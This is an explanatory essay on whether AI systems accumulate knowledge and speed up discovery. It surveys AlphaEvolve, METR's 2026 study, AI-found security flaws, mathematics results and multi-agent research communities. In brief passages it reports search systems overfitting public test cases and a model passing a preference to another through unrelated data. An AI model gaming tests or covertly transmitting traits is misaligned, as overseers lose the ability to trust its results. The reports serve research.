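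An AI system may not need the human record in domains where it can test its own ideas quickly. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program rediscovered human strategies and then surpassed them.

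Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so every game gave the program a reliable test. Most science has no such test. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed earlier methods, but Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that scientists may now concentrate on measuring more real molecules to improve later versions. The gain from absorbing the human record is largely a one-time gain. After that, the pace of AI progress depends on how hard it is to find out whether a new idea works.

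### How people and AI systems pass on knowledge

Brinkmann and colleagues, who include Henrich and Derex, use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that AI changes each part of cultural evolution. It adds new variants, such as AlphaGo Zero's strategies, and helps pass on existing ones when people learn from chatbots. It also influences which variants spread, because recommendation systems affect what people see and whom they follow.

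AI differs most from people in how easily it can be copied. People learn skills slowly and imperfectly, but a company can copy a trained model quickly and exactly. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, described how an employer of simulated human brains that needed workers who knew a new programming language would train one and then replace all the others with copies of it. The same reasoning applies to language models, and many copies can also share one memory.

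Copying a skill exactly does not improve it, and copies are exact only within one version of a model. When developers train the next version from scratch, it has to learn again from data and may not learn everything its predecessor could do. A shared memory can also spread one solution so fast that every copy of the model stops trying others, as happened in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups.

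Learning from other models' output also risks what researchers call model collapse, because models tend to reproduce common patterns too often and rare ones too seldom. If each version reproduced a rare technique 20 per cent less often than it appeared in its training data, the technique's share would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent after ten versions. Brinkmann and colleagues think human contributions may prevent this, though they expect machines could find ways to preserve variety without people.

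Language models also learn mainly from what people have recorded. A model trained on descriptions of a craft is in much the same position as the Tongan weavers with their tattered specimen. Its sources may describe the finished object without explaining how tightly to pull the fibres. Much laboratory skill also depends on unrecorded details like this. Even where written sources exist, models represent languages with little training data less accurately, so using models to edit texts in those languages could remove some of the languages' distinctive features.

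Machines can retain knowledge that people would find too complicated to learn. Scientists summarise observations in short theories partly because nobody could remember all the observations. Machines can pass on very large amounts of data without summarising it, so they could preserve a method that works but that nobody can explain.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) doubts that this would be enough for human culture to build on. It holds that the ratchet requires innovators to understand and communicate the principles behind their solutions. The history of Go suggests a weaker requirement. Professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then got better soon after AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without any explanation from AlphaGo of the principles behind its play, players adopted some of its moves and developed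 others that neither people nor AlphaGo had used. But they could see which moves won, and it is harder to see what works in medicine or economics.

### Language models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe language models as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They reject the idea that the models are intelligent agents on the way to something superhuman. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

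*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) describes language models as efficient at passing on existing knowledge but not as innovators, and suggests that machines may need more than large amounts of text and images to match what a child can do. A model would be evidence against this if it produced a previously unknown result that passed an independent test and that later work built on. The strength of that evidence would also depend on how much people had helped, such as by choosing the problem or picking one good answer from many.

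AlphaGo Zero meets most of these conditions within Go, but it isn't a language model and learned nothing from human culture. The distinction between language models and systems like AlphaGo Zero is becoming less clear, because developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo Zero. A model that learns from tests as well as text does more than pass on what people wrote. The claim that language models are not innovators dates from 2023, so it needs checking against the discoveries attributed to later systems.

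The claim that models are not agents is harder to refute, because much of it concerns which comparison is most useful. The comparison with a library would be a poor one for a system that chose its own long-term projects and kept improving its methods without people selecting the results. In a post that *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) reproduces, Farrell concedes that models had improved on various measures, but adds that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had begun to play down talk of human-level AI. This is weaker evidence, because a chief executive's choice of words is little guide to what the models are.

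Even if models are cultural technologies, progress need not be slow. Yudkowsky thinks writing and full-time specialists did more to speed up human thought than the extra people farming could feed. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich trace innovation to the connections between people, and a model that gave every researcher access to every field would add many connections. The gain might be large, but people would still have to choose the problems and test the answers, so their numbers and laboratories would continue to limit the pace.

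## What AI systems have discovered by recombining knowledge

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which had memorised nearly every known fact, had not "made a single new discovery" as far as he knew. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes him in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, its August 2026 survey of discoveries. His question challenges the view that recombining ideas is enough to produce discoveries, since a language model has an enormous number of ideas to combine.

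Patel was nearly right at the time. FunSearch, an early system from Google DeepMind, had used a language model to construct new mathematical objects, but there were few such cases. Even in September 2025, the Google researchers Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) called language models' successes in mathematical discovery "relatively few" in their post *AI as a research partner*. Within a year, AI systems had helped to settle several well-known mathematical problems and to find large numbers of security flaws. People or computers can check most of these discoveries with little effort.

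### How AlphaEvolve searches

To discover something by recombination, an AI system needs stored knowledge, a way to propose new combinations, and a test that selects the good ones. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has all three and uses them to improve computer programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and gives them all, with their scores, to a language model, which suggests changes to the code. AlphaEvolve then runs the changed program, scores it, and adds promising versions to the database for use in later rounds.

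AlphaEvolve draws on a language model trained on much of what people have written about programming and mathematics, and on a database of what the current search has found so far. Arthur and Polak's program, which wired circuits together at random, could draw only on its own earlier results. Better models also make better suggestions. FunSearch used small language models and needed millions of suggestions, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

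Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best previous method, from 1969, needed 49. Programmers can use the method on larger matrices by repeatedly dividing them into smaller blocks, which would save about 10 per cent of the multiplications for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices.

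In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. In some cases it also turned results for a few input values into a formula that works for all input values.

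Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. Google DeepMind (2025) reported speeding up one widely used operation in language models by up to 32.5 per cent. Another operation, used in training the company's Gemini models, became 23 per cent faster, but this reduced total training time by only 1 per cent. A search can greatly improve the quantity it optimises while only slightly improving what the whole system can do.

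### What the searches change

You can't tell from a better score whether a search has found a new idea or only adjusted an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems that work like AlphaEvolve. The runs covered 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming.

The systems most often adjusted numbers in an existing program. They changed an algorithm's structure less often, though such changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. Each run had 100 steps, but the path from the starting program to the best one typically contained only four to six changes, so most steps went into branches that did not produce the best program.

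Some gains also failed to carry over when the researchers rescored the programming solutions on hidden test cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one contest problem, one system's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden cases, while another's lost 1,610 despite a better public score. A program search can find flaws in its test as well as good solutions, just as the drug searches turned up molecules with misleading docking scores.

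### Why the test is often the limiting step

AlphaEvolve works only on problems that a computer can score, so it can't tackle anything that requires manual experiments. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) also contrasts algorithms, which are often cheap to evaluate, with laboratory work. (It adds that AlphaEvolve's supply of hypotheses is limited when it can't consult outside sources, so testing isn't the only constraint.)

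Even computer tests can be slow. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 computer-hours evaluating one candidate. A thousand such candidates would take a single machine more than 11 years. Google can run many tests at once, but the search can't build on a candidate until it has a score.

Language models can produce many plausible ideas even without a good way to test them, but Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* that these ideas are often repetitive. They built a system in which several copies of a model, each given a different academic background, search the literature and criticise each other's proposals. The resulting ideas were more varied, and their quality fell between that of rejected and accepted papers at a leading AI conference, although these judgements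 were based on descriptions of research that nobody had carried out.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. Suppose a drug project spends nine tenths of its time on tests and the rest on coming up with ideas, and the two can't overlap. An AI that produced ideas instantly would shorten the project by only a tenth. The same AI would shorten a software project by nine tenths if tests took up only a tenth of the time.

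Good evidence about AI in laboratories is scarce, and one prominent study has been discredited. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that scientists at a large company had discovered 44 per cent more materials with AI's help. MIT disowned the paper in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

### Predicting which combinations will work

AI can ease the testing bottleneck by choosing better candidates. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl put this argument into a model of recombination in 2018. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), better algorithms may guide scientists towards combinations that will yield valuable discoveries.

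If one in 1,000 combinations works, a laboratory that can test 100 a year will succeed about once a decade. If AI can pick candidates that work one time in 50, the laboratory will succeed about twice a year with the same number of tests. The faster pace won't last, though, unless the AI's predictions keep improving or the laboratory keeps getting new ingredients to combine.

In the draft *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) points out that AI can't help in this way if the values of the options are independent of each other. The pace of progress would then depend on the ability to test options. If the options have a hidden structure, AI could help a great deal, but nobody knows how much structure exists in most fields.

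### When AI joins distant ideas

Bazzichi and colleagues ask what kinds of combinations of ideas companies will pursue once they have AI. Thomas Edison, for example, combined two fairly distant ideas when he planned to distribute electric light to homes the way companies already distributed gas. In the model, distant combinations succeed less often than close ones but add more knowledge when they do.

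In the model, AI performs a share of the research tasks and makes every combination easier, especially distant ones. With the baseline settings, when AI does half of the tasks, a combination at distance 1 succeeds about 1.6 times as often as it would without AI, and one at distance 3 succeeds 4.5 times as often.

This should encourage companies to be more ambitious, but AI also helps their competitors. A successful company earns profits only until a rival displaces it, and distant combinations give rivals more opportunities. With enough automation, companies expect rivals to displace them so soon that they return to closer and safer combinations. In the baseline simulation, this happens once AI does about 80 per cent of the tasks.

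The expected growth rate of knowledge is

g = H · ln Q

where H is the number of innovations per year and Q is the factor by which each one multiplies the stock of knowledge. If an innovation arrives every ten years and raises knowledge by 50 per cent, growth is about 4.1 per cent a year. If AI doubles the number of innovations but each adds only 30 per cent, growth rises to 5.2 per cent. If each adds only 20 per cent, growth falls to 3.6 per cent.

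Growth therefore speeds up if the extra innovations, which come from easier combination and from new companies entering research, more than make up for each step being smaller. They always do in the baseline simulation. In another simulation, where distant innovations create more openings for rivals and extra companies get in each other's way less, growth peaks when AI does about 70 per cent of the tasks and then declines.

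The model in effect sets φ to 1. If φ is lower, as Bloom and colleagues' data suggest, more frequent innovation would bring only a one-off gain. The model is more useful for showing that AI could make distant combinations easier while companies attempt fewer of them.

The evidence on whether AI narrows research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 per cent. They also cite Hill and Stein, who found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after the release of AlphaFold2.

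### Security flaws

METR's survey looks for changes in the overall pace of discovery, whether or not anyone credits the discoveries to AI. The clearest change is in software security. The table shows how many flaws four projects or companies disclosed, and the last column shows how many of the 2026 flaws have some sign of AI involvement.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Annual pace compared with 2025 | Linked to AI |
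|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data online) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

The last column is a poor measure of what AI contributed. For cURL, 14 of the 15 flaws linked to AI are linked only because the finder worked for an AI security company. The column may also leave out flaws found with AI, because people who use it may not mention it.

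Many, but not all, of the new flaws are minor. cURL rated two flaws above its lowest severity level in 2025 and 14 in the first half of 2026, though only three of those 14 have a link to AI. The security company VulnCheck counted 45 per cent more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more that attackers had exploited. Exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, so this gap may narrow.

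Finding a security flaw in software is a kind of recombination, because it joins knowledge of common programming mistakes with the details of a particular program. The result can also be tested, since a working attack proves that the flaw is real. Anthropic reported that engineers without formal security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find flaws overnight and had a complete working attack by morning.

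### Mathematics

Mathematicians are producing more papers. The main online archive received an average of 368 new combinatorics papers a month in 2025, then 377 in January 2026 and 743 in July. These counts don't measure the value of the ideas in the papers.

Lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up in advance offer a better measure. METR found three problems from such lists that people had solved with AI in 2026:

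- Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a system of polynomial formulas passes a certain test, other polynomial formulas can always reverse it.
- Liam Price and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem about sieves, which are methods of removing numbers from a set.
- OpenAI's Astra model constructed a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite structures can't approximate in a particular way. This answered half of another problem.

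The last two are on a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green, who had not yet marked them as solved. Researchers settled 13 of Green's problems in the seven years to 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they settled three, counting the half-solved one and another that METR doesn't attribute to AI. At the earlier rate, three or more in eight months would happen by chance about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that mathematics has sped up.

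Paul Erdős left a long list of mathematical problems. They have been solved at a faster rate in 2026, many with AI's help, but METR's dates for older solutions are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain. Terence Tao estimated that AI had helped solve about 50 of the problems and that about 600 remained unsolved.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* reports ten results from Astra on longstanding problems, including the non-sofic group and three Erdős problems. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed two further results on the gaps between prime numbers.

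These results go well beyond passing on what people already know, so the 2023 description of language models as imitators is out of date, at least in mathematics. People still chose the problems, trained the models and checked the answers, and it is too early to tell how far later work will build on the results.

### Optimisation

The survey found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running efforts to improve an algorithm. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained a steady 50 or so rating points a year since 2013. The record for the fewest steps needed to multiply very large matrices was last broken in 2024, and every improvement to it came from a human proof.

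Several of the series could hardly have shown an effect by August 2026. The latest yearly speed comparison for Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, is from 2025. A prize for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia has had no new record since 2023. The most informative series come from two public contests to train small AI systems as fast as possible, nanoGPT and CIFAR-10. AI has contributed to records in both, but progress has not clearly sped up in either.

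AI companies may also be keeping their best improvements secret, which matters for progress inside those companies.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on questions that no computer can score. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, and gave each question to an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use a computer and carry out long tasks. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

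Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the two resulting papers on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave them a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' early ideas. But they discarded their most ambitious hypotheses after small, inconclusive tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

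They were better at criticising than at responding to criticism. A separate AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a better design. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the reviewer saw only bad papers, so it might reject good ones too.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they have not yet tested newer models. The study is good evidence that these agents lacked the judgement to tell a bad idea from a good one they had tested badly, and that proposing plausible combinations was not their main obstacle.

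### Cheap checking and spending

How easily results can be checked explains much of this uneven record. A working attack proves that a security flaw exists, and a computer can verify a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by doing the algebra. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such test and did badly. However, the optimisation contests have some of the easiest and clearest tests, and they have not obviously sped up. Discoveries therefore seem much easier for AI when results are easy to check, but they aren't guaranteed.

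Differences in spending could explain some of the rest. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing security flaws, and no chess program has attracted similar spending. But spending doesn't explain why the agents given unanswered research questions left so much of their budgets unused. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek also said that people had used a lot of AI on the nanoGPT contest with little success.

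In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported using AI to advance the state of the art on all five optimisation problems they attempted, at trivial cost. METR finds it puzzling that overall progress hasn't accelerated if improvements are so cheap. One possible explanation is that AI can find only a few improvements on each problem.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while AI agents pick fast but can reach only the lower ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

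λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share within the agents' reach (unrelated to the λ that measures duplicated research), x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

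Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements left, 60 of them within the agents' reach. Suppose also that people find 10 per cent of the remaining improvements each year, and that agents find 95 per cent of those within their reach in a year of work.

| Agents' work | Improvements found | Time people would need for the same progress |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 57 | 8.4 years |
| Second year | 2.8 | 8 months |
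| Third year | 0.1 | 2 weeks |

Measured over only the first year, the agents would appear to work eight times as fast as people. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that, in March 2026, agents could advance a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Running an agent twice would not double that progress.

The nanoGPT contest fits the model fairly well. Over 77 records, contestants reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human idea, a new training method called Muon, cut training time by 21 per cent and has since spread to much larger models. Two of the AI contributions used standard programming techniques and saved about 1 per cent each. In a similar project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of 11 per cent. He called the improvements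 real but not yet groundbreaking research.

One weakness of the model as an explanation is that it defines a low apple as whatever an agent can pick, so it can fit almost any record of discoveries after the fact. Mathematicians had tried for decades to settle the Jacobian conjecture, and few of them would have called it low-hanging. Another weakness is that the number of apples is fixed, whereas in Weitzman's model each new idea makes further combinations possible. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries make room for discoveries by agents, but they leave this effect out for simplicity.

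In another version of the model, the apples are improvements to AI itself, so picking them lets the next generation of agents reach higher. Progress then sustains itself without people if f(λ) · β is greater than 1, where f(λ) is how densely apples grow at the height the agents have reached and β is how much each apple adds to their reach. If the product stays at 0.8, each gain in reach is 0.8 times the one before, and the gains add up to five times the first. If it stays at 1.2, each gain is 1.2 times the one before, so the gains keep growing.

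### Telling a harvest from lasting faster discovery

In the example with 100 improvements, people found about ten a year before the agents arrived. After the agents finish, only 40 are left, and people find about four a year. A one-off harvest would produce a surge of discoveries followed by a slower pace than before, although the algorithm would still be better than it would have been without the agents. A thousandfold increase in search was also a one-off gain under a thin-tailed distribution. If discovery had become lastingly faster, the higher pace would continue without better agents.

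Frequent new models make it hard to tell a harvest from steady acceleration. If the next generation could reach 80 of the 100 improvements, it would bring another harvest, and a series of harvests a few months apart would look like steady acceleration. One way to distinguish them is to keep the same model working on the same problems. In Pelleriti and colleagues' mathematical runs, the best result typically came three quarters of the way through, and nothing improved on it after that. This looks like a harvest, although the runs were short, at 100 steps.

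Security flaws will provide a larger test. Nobody can discover a flaw again once programmers have fixed it, so if AI is working through a backlog, the number of new flaws found in cURL should eventually fall below its level before 2026, unless programmers add flawed code faster than they used to. The surge was less than eight months old when METR published its survey, so the survey's data can't show whether the number will fall.

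In mathematics, lasting acceleration may depend on whether AI can make useful partial progress. Tao compares current tools to machines that can jump two metres and so clear the lowest walls in a mountain range. He says they either succeed or fail, and have been very bad at finding intermediate stages for others to aim at. Arthur and Polak's program got stuck in a similar way when they removed an intermediate need from its list. If an AI system could identify worthwhile intermediate problems, progress would depend less on the arrival of more capable models.

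## Whether groups of AI agents accumulate knowledge

A company with a thousand AI agents can have them all try to prove the same theorem, or give each agent a different part of the proof. In both cases, every agent starts from what people already knew. The company can also let agents build on what earlier agents proved. Only this last approach is cumulative culture, but people making predictions about large groups of AI agents often confuse it with the other two.

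Language models normally stay fixed while people use them, so agents that run on them need a lasting record to build on. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated society of such agents, argues that they can accumulate culture over the long term only through artefacts that outlive the agents that made them, such as shared files. Developers can also train new agents to learn from older ones.

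### Learning from earlier generations

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied knowledge accumulation in small neural networks that learned by trial and error. In one task, an agent had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. The other tasks were to visit goals on a grid in the right order and to find a short route between cities. Each new generation started without its predecessors' knowledge but could watch the best agent of the previous generation. It saw that agent less and less often, and eventually had to act alone.

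The researchers compared these agents with single agents that had as much experience as several generations combined. On the digit task, one round of learning from predecessors was enough to beat an agent that had trained alone for the length of five generations, because the lone agent had settled too early on a mediocre approach. Resetting part of the lone agent's network also helped, so some of a new generation's advantage comes from a fresh start rather than inherited knowledge, though agents that had both did best.

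In one version, agents first practised with an expert that made deliberate mistakes. On the digit task, later generations accumulated less when the expert had been too accurate, apparently because the agents had learned to copy instead of exploring. They also did badly when the expert had been too random to be worth copying.

These experiments show accumulation but not open-ended growth. On the route task, agents trained over two generations beat a lone agent with five generations' worth of experience, but later generations improved much less. In their main experiments, Cook and colleagues also chose which agent the next generation would watch, whereas people must work out for themselves whom to copy.

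### A game of combining items

*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. According to *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), the game has 720 items, and 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, about 1.3 per cent.

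A single agent running on GPT-3.5 found no more items in 200 attempts than a player who chose at random. Nisioti and colleagues then put six agents in a group and showed each one which combinations its neighbours had tried. As in Derex and Boyd's remedy game, groups whose members worked in pairs and occasionally visited other pairs did better than groups in which every member saw what all the others had tried.

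However, this happened only when the researchers automatically gave each agent every item its neighbours made. Without that help, agents were slow to make items even after seeing the recipe, and the group's structure made no difference. An agent that reads another agent's notes still has to put them to use, even though a company can copy the model itself exactly.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, so current models may not share its failure to copy. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses the same game, with simulated players that approximate human choices, to search for better rules about who should share what. It measures success by the number of different items a group finds, which indicates little about how useful the items are.

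### Shared memories and skill libraries

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) built a group of small language models that learn from each other's answers, mostly to mathematics problems. A solution enters the group's shared memory only if every other model judges it correct, and the models then vote on which correct solutions are best. After collecting 1,024 solutions, the models train on them and move on to problems near the limit of their ability.

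The models' average scores on four tests rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. Training each model alone, by the best method Zhuang tried, produced much of this gain, and the group added another 2.9 to 6.5 points. The full system averaged 54.8 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent without the shared memory and 45.5 per cent without training on the solutions.

Removing the check by other models lowered the average the most, to 37.8 per cent, which is below the 41.5 per cent the models averaged before they learned from each other. A group can therefore accumulate mistakes as well as knowledge. Mathematics problems have definite answers, and models might agree on a wrong answer more often when a question is vaguer.

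Many agents now save what they learn as "skills", instructions or code that an agent can use later. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), a library that began with five skills grew to 41 on one set of questions and 235 on another. *SkillClaw* (2026) improves shared skills by pooling the experience of a group of agents. *OpenKAGE* (2026) merges agents' notes every few days. It combines different wordings of the same insight, records which claims several agents have confirmed, and checks whether two conflicting claims might both be true under different conditions, such as by day and by night. It passes on the code for skills unchanged, so sharing introduces no copying errors.

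A bigger library doesn't necessarily make agents more capable. To demonstrate cumulative culture, a study would have to show later skills building on earlier ones until they exceeded what one agent could work out alone. *GlossoGen* (2026) comes closer to showing this. Groups of language models invented their own languages, and some of these passed to new agents that couldn't have constructed them alone. But cumulative culture also requires later agents to improve the inventions they inherit.

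Good records can even hinder later agents. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing scientific papers with packages that include the code and the failed attempts. On five research tasks, records of past failures sped up later agents but could also keep a capable agent from trying approaches its predecessors hadn't. Winters's simulated societies had a similar problem, and some forgetting helped.

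### An artificial research community

*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) describes a network of agents that review each other's papers and keep the accepted ones in a shared archive. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tests a similar community, called Station, on current models.

Station has six agents at a time, running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They choose their own projects, publish in an archive and write to each other. An agent can stay for at most half a run, and its successor can inherit its name and private notes. New agents spend their first 20 turns without access to the archive or colleagues, so they have time to develop their own ideas.

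Du and Chung gave the agents the research questions from three recent AI papers but withheld the findings and blocked access to the web. They counted how many of the findings the agents rediscovered. For comparison, they gave two centrally directed systems the same questions and the same amount of time for experiments. The ranges in the table cover three models.

| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
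|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing network makes plans | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Whether language models' outputs have a simple structure | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How a network stores memories over time | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

It isn't clear how much of Station's lead comes from accumulation. Station also mixes models, has a supervisor that discourages agents from abandoning projects, and requires agents to reassess their work regularly. When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the reassessments, the score on the first question fell to 57.9 per cent, still far above the other systems. They didn't test Station without its archive or inherited notes. Chung also co-wrote the paper behind the first question, so an independent test would be more convincing.

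The agents were weakest at building on what they had found. For example, they could identify signals in the game-playing network that represented future moves, but they missed the deeper finding that the network plans both forwards and backwards. One of that paper's authors rated 24 proposals by the agents for research that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 75 per cent of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they concentrated on minor details.

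The agents did better on a question that had no reference answer, about how one language model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data such as lists of numbers. Some of their findings matched results that human researchers published after the agents' training data ended. The agents also found a way to repair failed transfers, which Du and Chung believe is new. Groups of current agents can therefore accumulate some knowledge, but there is little evidence yet that they build long chains of discoveries.

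### Whether more agents would make up for it

In an October 2026 post, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that running a huge number of AI agents would not compensate for each one building only a little on earlier work. He wrote that extra agents mainly bring speed. A hundred agents can solve a hundred separate problems at once, but on a single hard problem each added agent soon helps very little. He had already argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

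Naam compares the results of experiments with up to 100 agents to the assumptions behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion. He concludes that gains on harder problems are logarithmic or worse, so each doubling of the number of agents adds no more than the previous one did. He then extrapolates these curves to a billion agents.

The forecasts assume much more. According to Naam, in the model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. The table shows how much the results of such assumptions differ, with output given as a multiple of one agent's output. The last two rows illustrate diminishing returns and are not Naam's estimates.

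| Effect of doubling the number of agents | 100 agents | A billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| multiplies output by 2.6 | 570 | 2.5 trillion |
| multiplies output by 2 | 100 | 1 billion |
| multiplies output by 1.41 | 10 | 32,000 |
| adds a tenth of one agent's output | 1.7 | 4 |

In the idea production function, the first row corresponds to a λ of about 1.4 and the second to a λ of 1. In the last row, λ keeps falling as the group grows and is below 0.04 at a billion agents.

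Other evidence suggests that groups often add little. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with groups on four tests. The best type of group raised average performance by 8.7 and 8.1 per cent for two families of models and lowered it by 4.6 per cent for a third. According to Google Research's post about the study, groups can help greatly with tasks that divide into separate parts but may do worse than one agent when each step depends on the last.

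The extension to a billion agents is much less certain. Suppose a test has 60 problems that an agent solves one time in ten and 40 that it solves one time in a million, and that a computer can check the answers. One agent solves about six problems, and a hundred agents working independently solve 60. Ten thousand agents still solve about 60, so the score seems to have levelled off, but a million agents would solve about 85. The forecasts also concern the rate at which researchers find improvements, which, unlike a test score, has no maximum.

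Naam says he would like more data. He also discusses OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. That is about 100 years of work for one agent. He points out that the number of agents doesn't show what the additional ones contributed. OpenAI would have to repeat the run with fewer agents to find out.

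Better coordination might improve the returns. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many groups of agents relied on elaborate prompts and expects companies to train agents to cooperate instead. This is plausible, but we don't know how much such training would help. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the usual forecasts omit how quickly people get better at using large amounts of research effort at once.

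*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that copies of one model should work together better than people do, because they can all understand each other's text and any extra training that helps one can be shared with all of them. A reply objects that extra training on one task slightly harms performance on others, so developers probably couldn't merge what a million copies had learned separately. Written records avoid this problem, but agents then have to find what they need and use it.

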